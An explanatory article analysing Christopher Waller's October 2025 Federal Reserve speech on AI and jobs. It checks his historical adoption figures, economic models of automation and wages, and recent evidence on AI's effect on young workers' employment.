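# Christopher Waller's 2025 speech on artificial intelligence, innovation and employment

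## What did Waller say, and in what setting?

*Innovation at the Speed of AI* (2025) is a speech on artificial intelligence (AI) and the economy by Christopher Waller, a member of the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Waller gave it on 15 October 2025 at DC Fintech Week, an annual conference on financial technology, in Arlington, Virginia. He argued that AI will follow the same pattern as earlier technologies, but faster, with some jobs disappearing early and new jobs and higher living standards taking longer to arrive. He concluded that policymakers should let these changes happen and manage the risks.

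### The speaker and the occasion

The president nominates Federal Reserve governors and the Senate confirms them. A full term lasts 14 years, and the Federal Reserve says nobody may remove a governor for their policy views. The seven governors oversee the twelve regional Reserve Banks and share supervision of financial institutions with them, according to Federal Reserve History's *The Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*. All seven also sit on the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates. Governors therefore have influence over banks and the cost of borrowing, but the Board does not write AI law, pay for retraining or set unemployment benefits. Waller made a similar point about his limits the next day, when a questioner raised inequality. He replied that he had "one instrument" and could not aim it at particular groups, according to the transcript of the Council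 on Foreign Relations' *C. Peter McColough Series on International Economics With Christopher Waller* (2025).

Waller taught economics at Indiana University, the University of Kentucky and Notre Dame before becoming research director of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in 2009. He took office as a Federal Reserve governor in December 2020, and his term runs to January 2030, according to Federal Reserve History's *Christopher J. Waller*. When he moved to St. Louis, Notre Dame described him as an expert on monetary theory, dollarization (a country's use of the US dollar in place of its own currency) and the political economy of central banking. His specialty is money and the institutions that manage it, rather than labor markets or technology. He is the governor responsible for Reserve Bank operations and payment systems (Brookings, 2026), which makes a fintech conference a natural place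 for him to speak.

Waller was also a candidate to succeed Jerome Powell, whose term as Fed chair was to end in May 2026. In early September 2025 President Donald Trump named him as one of his top three choices, Wingrove (2025) reported. Five days before the speech WTMA (2025), a radio station relaying a CNBC story, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had cut the list from eleven names to five, with Waller still on it. On 16 October Waller told a television interviewer that his interview for the post had been great but that he had not spoken to the president, according to the notes in investingLive's *Fed's Waller: Not much has changed over the last six weeks*. Later that month Axios' *What to know about Trump's finalists to replace Powell as Fed chair* (2025) put his odds on the prediction market Polymarket at 23 percent, second to the White House adviser Kevin Hassett. The job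 went to another finalist, the former governor Kevin Warsh. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) quotes him as chairman in November 2026.

Little besides its timing suggests that the speech was part of a campaign for promotion. Waller praised American risk-taking and criticized European regulation while the US president was deciding whether to promote him. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Waller complained that critics had called him political in June, when he warned that the labor market was weaker than it looked, and said the data had since proved him right.

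*DC Fintech Week* (2025), a conference notice from the industry group Global Digital Finance, lists the 15 October keynotes at HQ2, Amazon's second headquarters. It also includes special thanks to Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud computing arm. Waller confirmed the venue the next day, when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that he had given a speech "down at Amazon".

Waller included the usual footnote saying that the views were his own and not necessarily those of his colleagues. He took no position on the next interest rate decision, which was two weeks away. Later, at the Council, he supported a cut of a quarter of a percentage point.

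### The argument

Waller opened by contrasting "doomers", who are convinced that new technologies will destroy jobs, widen inequality and concentrate power, with "techno-optimists", who expect an unprecedented leap in productivity, growth and creativity, provided that society lets the technology spread. He thought the truth was probably "somewhere in between", and that an economic policymaker's job was to separate hype from sound analysis. But later in the speech he leaned toward the optimists. He explained that economists are typically techno-optimists because, in his view, history has repeatedly shown new technology leading to growth and more employment, and his closing advice was consistent with techno-optimism.

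He then said that three things about major technological change "repeat" through history: it is constant and nearly always disruptive, it shifts power in ways that people find unsettling, and it reliably raises productivity and living standards.

On the first, he briefly cited electricity, cars, personal computers, the internet and smartphones to argue that people take up each new technology faster than the last, and that AI is spreading faster still. He had social as well as economic disruption in mind. Video calls help families keep in touch across long distances, but he also described walking into a party and finding half the guests staring at their screens.

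The speech's most important caveat concerns how quickly workers affected by AI will adjust. Waller said he tended to believe that they would also move through their transition faster, "but no one really knows", and he added that such predictions were beyond his powers as a policymaker. People displaced by a technology may not find new work as quickly as companies adopt it. A company can install software in a month, while a call center worker may need years to train for something else, or may have to move. Much of the speech's optimism depends on re-employment roughly keeping pace with adoption, and Waller presented his view on this as a hunch.

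Economists call a technology general-purpose if, like electricity, it spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Michael Barr, another Federal Reserve governor, defined the term in much the same way in a February 2026 speech and thought AI increasingly likely to qualify. Governor Lisa Cook had already called AI "the next general-purpose technology" in a July 2025 speech (Federal Reserve, 2025). Waller groups AI with such technologies and plainly treats it as one, but he never uses the phrase. In *Operationalizing AI at the Federal Reserve* (2026), a speech he gave four months after his 2025 speech, "general-purpose" describes only the AI tools that the Fed provides to its own staff.

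The missing term matters a little, because most of the new jobs would have to come from the "further inventions" in the definition. Electric motors created some jobs directly, but many more people worked in the factories, appliance makers and repair trades that grew up around electricity, and those took time to develop. Waller's argument depends on something similar happening with AI. He supports this with a historical analogy but doesn't explain the mechanism.

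His second theme was power, and he used Johannes Gutenberg's printing press as his model. He said it took power over the written word from the Catholic Church and democratized it. Personal computers moved power from the people who managed mainframes to individual users, and the internet moved it from major news outlets to anyone with a webpage. AI, he predicted, will move power from "experts" to "nonexperts". He saw this already happening in software coding, and gave the examples of a nurse with an AI diagnostic tool and a technician who uses a generative model to troubleshoot complex equipment, who can both take on more advanced work than before.

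The people who lose out are those who collect economic rents, which are payments above what it would take to get the work done. If few people can write a certain kind of software, for instance, they can charge a premium, which shrinks once an AI tool lets many others write it. Waller was untroubled by that loss and said it would improve life for everyone else. But his examples all concern the users of AI. He had listed concentration of power among the doomers' fears, and the companies that build and run AI systems are the obvious candidates to hold that power. He did not discuss them, beyond saying that competition has usually driven down the cost of great American innovations.

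Waller then turned to jobs and described a "time inconsistency" between costs and benefits, by which he meant that the disruption arrives first and the benefits take time. (Economists normally use the phrase for a plan that looks best when someone makes it but is no longer worth carrying out when the time comes.) He said it is also easier to see which jobs will go than which will appear. When cars arrived, saddlemakers were clearly in trouble, but it was much less obvious that their skills could be used to make car seats, or that the auto industry would create many more jobs at much better pay. Ten years ago, he said, hardly anyone could have imagined that social media would make "influencer" an established occupation.

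The argument contains two separate claims. The first is about foresight. New jobs may be appearing at a healthy rate even though nobody could have named them in advance, in which case the gloom is mostly a failure of imagination and displaced workers have other jobs to move into. The second is about timing. If the old jobs vanish some years before the new ones appear, people are out of work in the meantime, however good the eventual outcome. The saddlemaker and the influencer mainly illustrate the first claim.

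In unscripted remarks, Waller leaned toward the more worrying claim. In the question session after the speech, he said that AI was advancing so quickly that job losses would show up before "we really see the new jobs", and that this would be fundamentally different from the past, as American Banker reported in *Waller: Policymakers 'must let the disruption occur' in AI*. He thought it might be a couple more years before the new jobs appeared, according to investingLive's *Fed's Waller: AI is moving so fast we'll see job losses before new jobs* (2025). The next day he told the Council on Foreign Relations that old jobs had usually disappeared slowly enough for new ones to come along, but he worried that this time they would go faster than anyone could work out what the new ones were. Although he was unsure about the timing, he still had "no doubt" that new jobs would come, which is a more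 confident position than "no one really knows" might suggest.

In the prepared text, Waller cited early employment data, a survey of businesses and remarks from his own contacts in retail as evidence that the pattern was already repeating. He then turned to his third theme, the long-run gains, rejecting Karl Marx's prediction that machines would replace workers on a massive scale. He placed AI in the tradition of creative destruction, economist Joseph Schumpeter's 1942 term for growth in which new products and firms displace old ones. For example, the horse-drawn carriage trade shrinks because the car is better, and the economy as a whole ends up richer.

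Waller noted that the latest Nobel Prize in economics had gone partly to work on this subject. (He said the award came "last week", but it had been announced two days earlier.) According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2025), half of the prize went to Joel Mokyr, a historian of technology and growth, and the other half to Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who built a mathematical model of creative destruction in 1992. In their model, a firm that invents a better product earns extra profits until somebody improves on it. Firms fund research in the hope of earning those profits, and those that succeed ruin the firms whose products they replace.

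The prize supports Waller up to a point. In a footnote he cited Mokyr's view that a society must be open to new ideas and allow change if it is to grow, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warned that established companies and interest groups may otherwise block innovation. But Waller left out the Academy's point that creative destruction produces conflicts, which societies have to manage constructively if they want innovation to continue. On that view, looking after the losers may help sustain innovation. The losers in the Academy's summary are also companies with outdated products, whereas Waller was talking mostly about workers, who still need an income if their employer closes.

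Waller relied on labor productivity, or output per hour worked, to judge whether the gains from AI had arrived. He called it a "crucial question" whether AI would bring faster productivity growth, which he said tends to raise real incomes without adding to inflation. He said, "As a monetary policymaker, I'm hoping that AI delivers," but otherwise said little about monetary policy.

He also warned that some benefits will never show up in gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of what an economy produces. Google Maps makes sightseeing in a foreign city easier, but the time it saves a tourist is not a market transaction. Nor is the time people would save if AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, took over planning vacations, paying bills or making medical appointments. GDP would rise only if people spent some of that time on paid work. The point about measurement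 is reasonable, but it also makes the optimistic case harder to test, because there could always be unmeasured gains at home when GDP disappoints.

### What policymakers should do

Waller accepted that AI brings risks, and said fraud, disinformation, bias and cybersecurity threats were already emerging. The task, he said, is "to manage those risks without slowing the innovation that drives growth". He preferred what he described as an American habit of experimenting first to a European habit of regulating first. In his view, the United States takes reasonable steps to reduce risks and does not try to avoid them altogether. He said the Fed itself was "learning by doing", and mentioned a session on AI in payments that he would convene the following week.

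Waller concluded that the challenge was to help workers and firms adjust, so that greater efficiency leads to higher real wages and sustained growth. He also said that "we must let the disruption occur", confident that the long-run gains will outweigh any short-run harm.

The more natural reading of "let the disruption occur" is that governments should not hold back the technology to protect existing jobs, but should help people cope with the results, since Waller also spoke of helping workers. But he named no government program for doing so, such as unemployment insurance, public retraining or wage subsidies. The only retraining he mentioned was what some businesses were already giving their own staff. This may be ordinary caution for a central banker, since Congress decides on such programs and Fed officials generally avoid telling it how to spend money. He was less cautious about regulation,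 though the Fed doesn't decide that either, at least outside banking.

He also said there would "surely be losers and winners", but then set aside how AI's gains would be distributed and discussed how to measure them. His closing comparison of long-run benefits with short-run costs therefore applies to the economy as a whole. It offers a worker who bears the costs and sees few of the benefits only help with adjusting, which Waller mentioned but did not describe.

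## Do earlier technologies show that the jobs will come back?

Waller bases his confidence that AI will create new jobs almost entirely on history. Most of the figures he cited are right or nearly right, but they are weaker evidence about AI than he suggested.

### How fast did earlier technologies spread?

Waller said that electricity was a curiosity in the 1880s, that half of American homes had it by 1920, and that 85 percent had it by 1945. His description of the 1880s is fair, since Thomas Edison's first commercial power station opened in New York in 1882 and initially served 59 customers, according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. But the 1920 figure is too high. Vidart (2024), in *Revisiting the Link Between Electrification and Fertility*, puts the share of households with electricity at 15 percent at the start of the 1910s and 35 percent at the end. The country reached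 half in the mid-1920s. Waller may have used a figure for nonfarm homes, close to half of which had electricity in 1920.

His figure for 1945 fits the official counts from before and after. The Census Bureau found electric lights in 78.7 percent of homes in 1940 and 94.0 percent in 1950, though farms still lagged well behind cities. He was also right that nearly half of homes had a refrigerator by 1940. According to the Census Bureau's *Refrigeration Equipment for Occupied Units, by Divisions and States*, 44.1 percent had a mechanical one and another 27.1 percent still used ice.

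Waller said car registrations rose from 140,000 in 1906 to 23 million in 1929. The 1929 figure is correct, but the 1906 figure probably comes from the wrong line of the table. The Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997) lists 105,900 cars for 1906 and 140,300 for 1907. *Households, by farm-nonfarm residence*, by Brower, Ruggles and Sutch, lists 18.4 million households in 1906, so 105,900 cars would be one for every 174 households.

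Neither error weakens Waller's argument much. Electricity spread more slowly than he said, which supports his claim that adoption has sped up, and cars spread only slightly faster than he said.

It matters more that Waller changed how he measured adoption. He measured electricity by the share of homes that had it, but said personal computers were "widespread" within 20 years, the internet within 12, and smartphones "universal" within six, without defining either word. Smartphones were far from universal in 2013, six years after the first iPhone, when the Pew Research Center found that 56 percent of American adults owned one.

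Adoption did speed up when measured consistently, and "twice as fast" is about right. Electricity took a little over 40 years from Edison's power station to reach half of homes. Home computers took a little over 20 years from the first mass-market models of 1977, since a Census Bureau survey found them in 51 percent of households in 2000.

Waller's remark that AI is "moving even more rapidly" holds for overall use of generative AI, but at work, where jobs are at stake, the pace looks more like that of computers in the 1980s. Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, cited an estimate by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming that generative AI spread through workplaces about as fast as computers did after the IBM PC came out. The same economists found that overall use, including use at home, grew faster than use of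 either the PC or the internet.

Generative AI has spread very quickly compared with industrial machinery. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) cites a finding that only 45 percent of US manufacturing workers were exposed to robotics in 2016–18, half a century after the first major advances. AI has spread quickly partly because people already had computers, phones and the internet. An office worker can open a chatbot on an existing computer, while a factory has to buy a robot and rearrange the production line around it.

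Estimates of business use also depend heavily on the question. Barr reported that 17 percent of US firms said in a December 2025 Census Bureau survey that they used AI in their business functions, rising to about 30 percent among firms with more than 250 employees. In a McKinsey survey of mostly large firms, 88 percent said they had used AI in at least one function, but most of those firms were still experimenting or running pilots.

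### Why productivity takes longer

People can adopt a technology long before it makes the economy much more productive. Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, used electricity as an example in the bank's *The AI Moment?* (2026). She dated Michael Faraday's generation of electric current to 1830 and counted nearly 100 years from then until electricity boosted productivity growth. Inventors first had to develop practical motors, and builders had to put up a grid. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved some money, but the large gains came when firms redesigned the factory floor and retrained their workers.

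Daly thought much of the current use of AI resembled the simple motor swap. A bank that uses AI to check loan documents saves time, for example, but its lending process stays the same. She said in February 2026 that most economy-wide studies had found limited evidence that AI affected productivity.

The hundred-year figure depends on the starting date. The delay is roughly 40 years if counted from Edison's power station. Daly herself traced AI back to the 1940s and 1950s, which would mean that much of the delay has already passed. The history gives reason to expect a lag but little idea of how long this one should be.

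There is also evidence of a lag inside individual firms. Barr cited research on manufacturers in which productivity follows a J-shape, falling at first as firms adjust and later rising above its starting level in those that persist. Some gains may never reach the workplace. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used internet browsing data to compare people's time online before and after they took up ChatGPT. Time spent on productive activities stayed the same and digital leisure increased, which the paper interprets as people finishing their online chores faster and spending the time saved on leisure. That supports Waller's point about benefits outside GDP, but these time savings don't create many jobs.

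*AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024) cites a fairly optimistic Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth, about the same as the increase that followed the electric motor and the personal computer.

A slow reorganization delays the new industries that would hire workers, but it may also delay layoffs, because a firm that has automated only its document checks still needs most of its loan officers. The danger for workers is that layoffs come well before the new jobs, a case Waller raised in his question session.

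### Saddlemakers and influencers

Waller's examples of the saddlemaker and the influencer are a fair reminder that new jobs are hard to name in advance. They can't show how many displaced people found new work, how long it took or what it paid, and Waller did not say how many saddlemakers went on to make car seats.

Electricians are a better example, because the census counted them. The United States had about 1,200 in 1880, 50,717 in 1900 and 212,964 in 1920, according to the Census Bureau, and now has more than a million. Electricity also changed other people's work. Gaggl, Gray and colleagues, in *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?*, compared US areas between 1910 and 1940 and found that new high-voltage lines raised the share of workers employed as operatives, who mostly ran machines. Because power companies might have built lines where industry was already growing, the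 economists used each area's potential for hydroelectric power, which depends on geography, to isolate the effect of the lines.

The broadest evidence is *New Frontiers* (2024), in which David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller traced new job titles through eight decades of census records. They found that about 60 percent of US workers in 2018 did kinds of work that did not exist in 1940. This strongly supports Waller's claim about foresight, because a forecaster in 1940 who listed every existing occupation would have missed the work that most Americans were doing in 2018.

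But the same research complicates his claim that disruption leads to new work. New job titles tended to appear where inventions made workers' output more valuable or where demand was growing. Inventions that automated an occupation's tasks slowed the appearance of new work there. Before 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, more of it has been in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. A displaced clerk may not qualify for the professional jobs and may have to take a pay cut to work in services.

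Telephone operators are a rare case in which researchers could follow the displaced workers themselves. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the US telephone network, city by city, and eliminated most operators' jobs there. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024) compares cities that switched at different times. Young women who came of age after the change were as likely to have jobs as before, because clerical and service work grew. But a decade later, women who had been operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

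So the jobs came back, but they went largely to other people. This is a problem for Waller's argument that AI repeats the old pattern faster. Past economies absorbed much of the shock as older workers retired and younger ones chose different careers. If AI changes an occupation in five years, there is little time for that, and many more people have to switch occupations mid-career.

### The case against Marx

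Waller said Karl Marx was wrong to treat machines as substitutes for workers, because capital and labor are complements, so more machines raise the demand for workers. His evidence was that the US capital stock, adjusted for inflation, is seven times as large as in 1950, yet unemployment was 4.4 percent in September 1950 and 4.3 percent in August 2025. Both rates match the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures.

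A standard textbook model shows what he had in mind. Suppose that output is

*Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)*

where *K* is capital, *L* is labor, *A* is the level of technology and *a* is capital's share of income, usually about one third. In a competitive market, firms pay a worker what one more worker would add to output:

*wage = (1−a) × A × (K/L)^a*

Wages rise with capital per worker. A worker with an excavator moves more earth than one with a shovel, so an employer will pay more for that worker's time.

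About 59 million Americans had jobs in 1950, and about 163 million did in August 2025, roughly 2.8 times as many. If capital grew sevenfold, capital per worker grew about 2.5 times. With *a* at one third, that alone would raise wages by about 36 percent. Actual output per hour more than quadrupled, and in the model most of the remaining growth comes from *A*, which covers better technology and skills.

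This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks that more machines must make workers poorer. But the model leaves out unemployment. It assumes that wages adjust until everyone who wants a job has one, so extra capital raises pay. It also treats new capital as more of the same equipment, while the usual worry about AI is that a new kind of machine will do what the worker does now.

The unemployment rate is a poor test in any case. The official definition generally covers only people who are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks. A machinist who loses a job to a robot, searches for a year and gives up is no longer counted as unemployed. The rate also rises and falls with the business cycle. It was 6.5 percent in January 1950, eight months before Waller's starting point, and the capital stock hardly changed over those eight months.

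The share of people with jobs is more informative than the unemployment rate. Among American adults, it rose from about 56 percent in 1950 to just under 60 percent in August 2025, which seems to support Waller's argument. But that total combines a huge rise in women's paid work with a fall in men's. Among men aged 25 to 54, few of whom are students or retired, the share with jobs fell from more than 90 percent in the early 1950s to about 86 percent in 2025, a decline that the steady unemployment rate does not show. Automation is only one of the suspected causes, along with trade, disability and prison records.

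Hourly pay after inflation has roughly tripled since 1950, which is hard to explain with Marx's theory. But pay has grown more slowly than output. Labor's share of income in the business sector averaged about 64 percent between 1947 and 2000 and had fallen to the mid-50s by 2025. Economists disagree about how much of the decline came from automation and how much from dominant firms, globalization or the way statisticians count self-employment income. The textbook model above can't explain the decline, because it keeps labor's share constant.

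### What happens when machines take over tasks?

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which reduces the demand for labor. Two other effects increase that demand. First, cheaper production lets firms sell more and leaves customers with money to spend on other things, so there is more work in the tasks people still do. Second, new technology creates tasks in which people have an advantage, as computers did with programming.

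Suppose a call center has 100 people answering calls and AI takes over 60 percent of the calls. The remaining 40 percent need only 40 people. All 100 keep their jobs only if total call volume rises to 2.5 times its old level, since 40 percent of that equals the old volume. A smaller increase is enough if the remaining calls are the difficult ones. If those calls took up 60 percent of staff time, for instance, volume would have to rise to only about 1.7 times its old level.

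People don't phone their bank more than twice as often because each call costs the bank less, so most of the replacement jobs would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from checking the AI's answers, or from hotels and hospitals where customers spend the money they save.

In the textbook model, the average wage equals labor's share of income times output per worker. If automation cuts labor's share from two thirds to one half, output per worker has to rise by a third to keep wages where they were. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry most about "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace a worker but don't save much money. For example, an automated phone menu that annoys callers eliminates a job but adds little to anyone's income.

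They estimated that from 1947 to 1987, automation reduced the demand for labor in the United States by about 0.48 percent a year, while new tasks raised it by about 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017, the loss grew to about 0.70 percent a year and the gain shrank to about 0.35 percent. These estimates rely on a model that uses changes in labor's share within industries, not a direct count of tasks. But they suggest that the postwar balance Waller relies on had weakened before generative AI arrived.

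Earlier machines automated many existing tasks too, so economists who expect AI to break the pattern have to assume that it will also learn the new tasks about as fast as they appear, and do them more cheaply than people can. Barr gave a reason to take this possibility seriously. Older machines and software followed rules that people wrote, which mostly limited them to routine work, but AI models learn from examples and can pick up complex tasks that nobody knows how to write rules for. In the most extreme of his scenarios, a "jobless boom", output soars while a large share of the population becomes essentially unemployable.

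The economist Wassily Leontief made a similar argument in the 1980s using horses. For most of the nineteenth century, new technology such as the railroad increased the demand for horses, because they hauled goods to and from the station. Demand collapsed once engines were good enough to replace them. On this view, Waller's car example should compare today's workers with the horses rather than with the workers of that time.

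The usual reply is that people, unlike horses, can retrain, and that they are also the customers, some of whom will pay extra for a human nurse or musician. And as long as computing power is scarce, it makes sense to use it where it is most valuable and leave other work to people, even if AI could do everything better. This last argument, from comparative advantage, is sound, but it implies only that people will have work to do and doesn't guarantee any minimum level of pay. Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) considers the extreme case in which computers can do all economically valuable work. People still have jobs in that model, but the cost of the computing power needed to replace them caps their wages, and labor's share of income shrinks toward zero.

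Earlier technologies can't show whether AI will get that far, because none of them came close. They are better evidence of what would happen if AI automated a good deal of work but people kept an advantage in much of the rest.

### Did light regulation put America ahead of Europe?

Waller's last historical claim is that the United States embraced the World Wide Web 30 years ago while regulations and legacy industries held Europe back. He said the result was jobs and "broadly shared prosperity that handily outpaced the European Union".

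Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer, in *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States* (2008), found that output per hour grew by 2.4 percent a year in western Europe and 1.2 percent in the United States from 1973 to 1995. From 1995 to 2006, it grew by 1.5 percent a year in Europe and 2.3 percent in the United States. Technology is a large part of the gap. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, concluded in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024) that, excluding the main digital industries, productivity growth was broadly similar in Europe and the United States from 2000 to 2019.

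Regulation may explain some of Europe's weakness in those industries, and Draghi complained about it at length. He also blamed national markets that remain separate in practice, a shortage of risk capital for young firms, and expensive energy. A startup in Ohio can sell to more than 300 million people in one language and under mostly the same rules, which would be an advantage even if Europe repealed all its digital laws. Europe also had a sovereign debt crisis in the early 2010s. Part of the difference in total growth comes from population, which has risen since 1995 by more than a quarter in the United States and by about 5 percent in the countries that now make up the EU.

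Van Ark and colleagues traced much of the divergence to services such as retail and wholesale trade. American chains used computers to run huge stores and warehouses, while European planning laws often made such stores hard to build. This explanation does involve regulation, but of land and shops rather than the web.

The most direct test, *Americans Do IT Better* (2012) by Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen, compared workplaces in Britain owned by American multinationals with those owned by other foreign multinationals. All operated under British and EU rules, but the American-owned workplaces got more productivity out of their computers. The economists attributed this largely to how American firms manage people, including promoting good performers and removing bad ones more quickly. American regulation might have shaped those practices, since it is easier to fire people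 in the United States, but internet policy is an unlikely cause.

"Broadly shared" is the weakest part of the claim. Thomas Blanchet, Lucas Chancel and Amory Gethin found in *Why Is Europe More Equal than the United States?* (2022) that income inequality had grown in nearly all European countries since 1980, but much less than in the United States.

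## What did he claim about jobs and productivity, and what does the evidence show?

Waller relied mainly on one study for his claim that AI was already reducing employment. He said Stanford economists had found that employment had fallen about 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to those less affected. The number is correct, but it applies only to workers aged 22 to 25, a limit Waller did not mention. Employment among older workers in the same occupations was steady or growing.

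### The Stanford study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Its sample covered 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, including at least 250,000 aged 22 to 25, and ran through July 2025. The government's monthly household survey reaches only about 50,000 employed people of all ages, too few to follow young workers in particular occupations.

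For their main measure of exposure, the economists used existing ratings in which GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes, with no loss of quality. A task counts in full if the model alone could save that much time, and as half if it would need extra software. Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks. If the model could speed up four of them that much alone and another four with extra software, the occupation scores (4 + 2)/10, or 0.6. The economists then sorted occupations into five groups by score. The ratings measure what AI could do, whether or not any employer uses it that way.

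The 13 percent figure comes from comparing workers within the same firm, which keeps a bad year at one company from looking like an effect of AI. In the raw data, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 6 percent between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older workers in the same occupations rose 6 to 9 percent.

Waller didn't say that the 13 percent shortfall was among workers aged 22 to 25, so the loss sounded more than ten times as large as it was. That age group held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the ADP sample in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. If its share was similar in the exposed occupations, the shortfall amounts to about 1 percent of all employment there. The loss also differs from the one in his saddlemaker example, because experienced workers kept their jobs while employers hired fewer beginners.

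Waller said the declines were mainly in "support and administrative roles", which tend to be automated first. That fits customer service, one of the two occupations the economists featured most prominently. The other was software development, which is well-paid professional work that earlier automation mostly expanded. Employment of 22- to 25-year-old developers had dropped nearly 20 percent from its late-2022 peak. Waller's business contacts gave him a more accurate picture, since he said retailers were cutting back on both call centers and IT.

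### What has happened since?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine* in August 2026, with data through June. They found no widespread job displacement. Employment in the sample had grown about 6 percent since November 2022, and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But the gap for young workers had widened.

Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). On the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. The original 13 percent figure was calculated differently, so comparing it with the 19 percent overstates how much the gap grew.

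The exposed occupations employed about 57 percent of this age group in 2022, so their decline eliminated about 6 percent of the group's jobs. Growth in other occupations offset most of that loss, adding back about 4 percent. Young people's employment therefore fell about 2 percent, while employment of workers aged 35 to 40 rose 11 percent. The new jobs did not necessarily offer similar pay. Home health aide is one of the occupations where the youngest workers gained most, and aides earn far less than programmers.

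The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people. After 2022, young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, as did workers in general. Other research besides *Canaries in the Coal Mine* also found a hiring slowdown. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) cites research by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum in which firms that adopted AI cut early-career hiring by 22 percent from 2023.

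The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar split between overall employment and employment in particular groups. It cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment, and a British study that found firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, particularly of junior staff.

Economists told Fed Chairman Kevin Warsh in November 2026 that AI use was "wide but shallow" and that white-collar workers might experience a "China shock", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). The original China shock was the surge of Chinese imports after 2000, which devastated some American manufacturing towns for years while national unemployment stayed fairly low. Steady overall employment therefore doesn't rule out lasting harm to the workers most affected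 by AI.

### Is AI the cause?

The Stanford economists call their results descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that AI mostly did not cause it. Both work for Google, which has a stake in the answer, but their argument should still be judged on its merits.

They were responding to the November 2025 version, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues had put the relative decline at 16 percent. Almost half of the drop among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out. Few companies could have reorganized their work around a new and unreliable chatbot that quickly. Job postings in the most exposed occupations had also peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Fed began raising interest rates. Information, finance and professional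 services, which employ many of the exposed workers, are sensitive to borrowing costs.

Iscenko and Curto Millet also explain why a general hiring freeze can appear to target young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody joins or loses a job for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Every older group stays the same size because as many workers age into it as age out.

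The argument fits the early part of the decline better than the later part. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says that, with the broadest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier ones were probably due to something other than AI. But the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked. Employment of young workers grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates only reduced that difference to 17.8 points.

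Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference shrank from 17.9 points to 9.1. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8.0 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Graduates may have been struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, but if AI was the reason, the adjustment removes part of the effect the economists wanted to measure.

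Education may not explain everything, because a similar gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), in a version with data into 2026, examines the quarter of occupations whose exposure grew most as AI improved. In those occupations, employment of workers under 30 fell by about 9 percent over three years, and by about 15 percent among those without a bachelor's degree.

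The ADP sample has limits too, because it overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and it shows a larger gap than national surveys do. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. AI probably accounts for some of the recent decline in entry-level hiring, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. Waller was right to treat the study as an early sign, but he attributed the whole decline to AI, which the economists had not done.

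### What did employers say?

Retailers told Waller that they were shrinking mostly by not replacing people who left. Some saw potential for "downsizing next year".

Waller also cited a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, described in *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (Ben Hyman and colleagues, 2025). It found that 40 percent of service firms in the New York and northern New Jersey region used AI, up from 25 percent a year earlier. Among manufacturers, use rose from 16 to 26 percent. About 1 percent of the service firms using AI had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months, down from 10 percent in the 2024 survey, but 13 percent expected to do so in the next six.

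Waller summarized most of this fairly, including the expected increase in layoffs. He slightly misstated one point when he said that firms were "using the technology to retrain employees", since they were mainly retraining employees to use the technology. The survey covers only one region, and a firm's expectations are weak evidence of what it will do.

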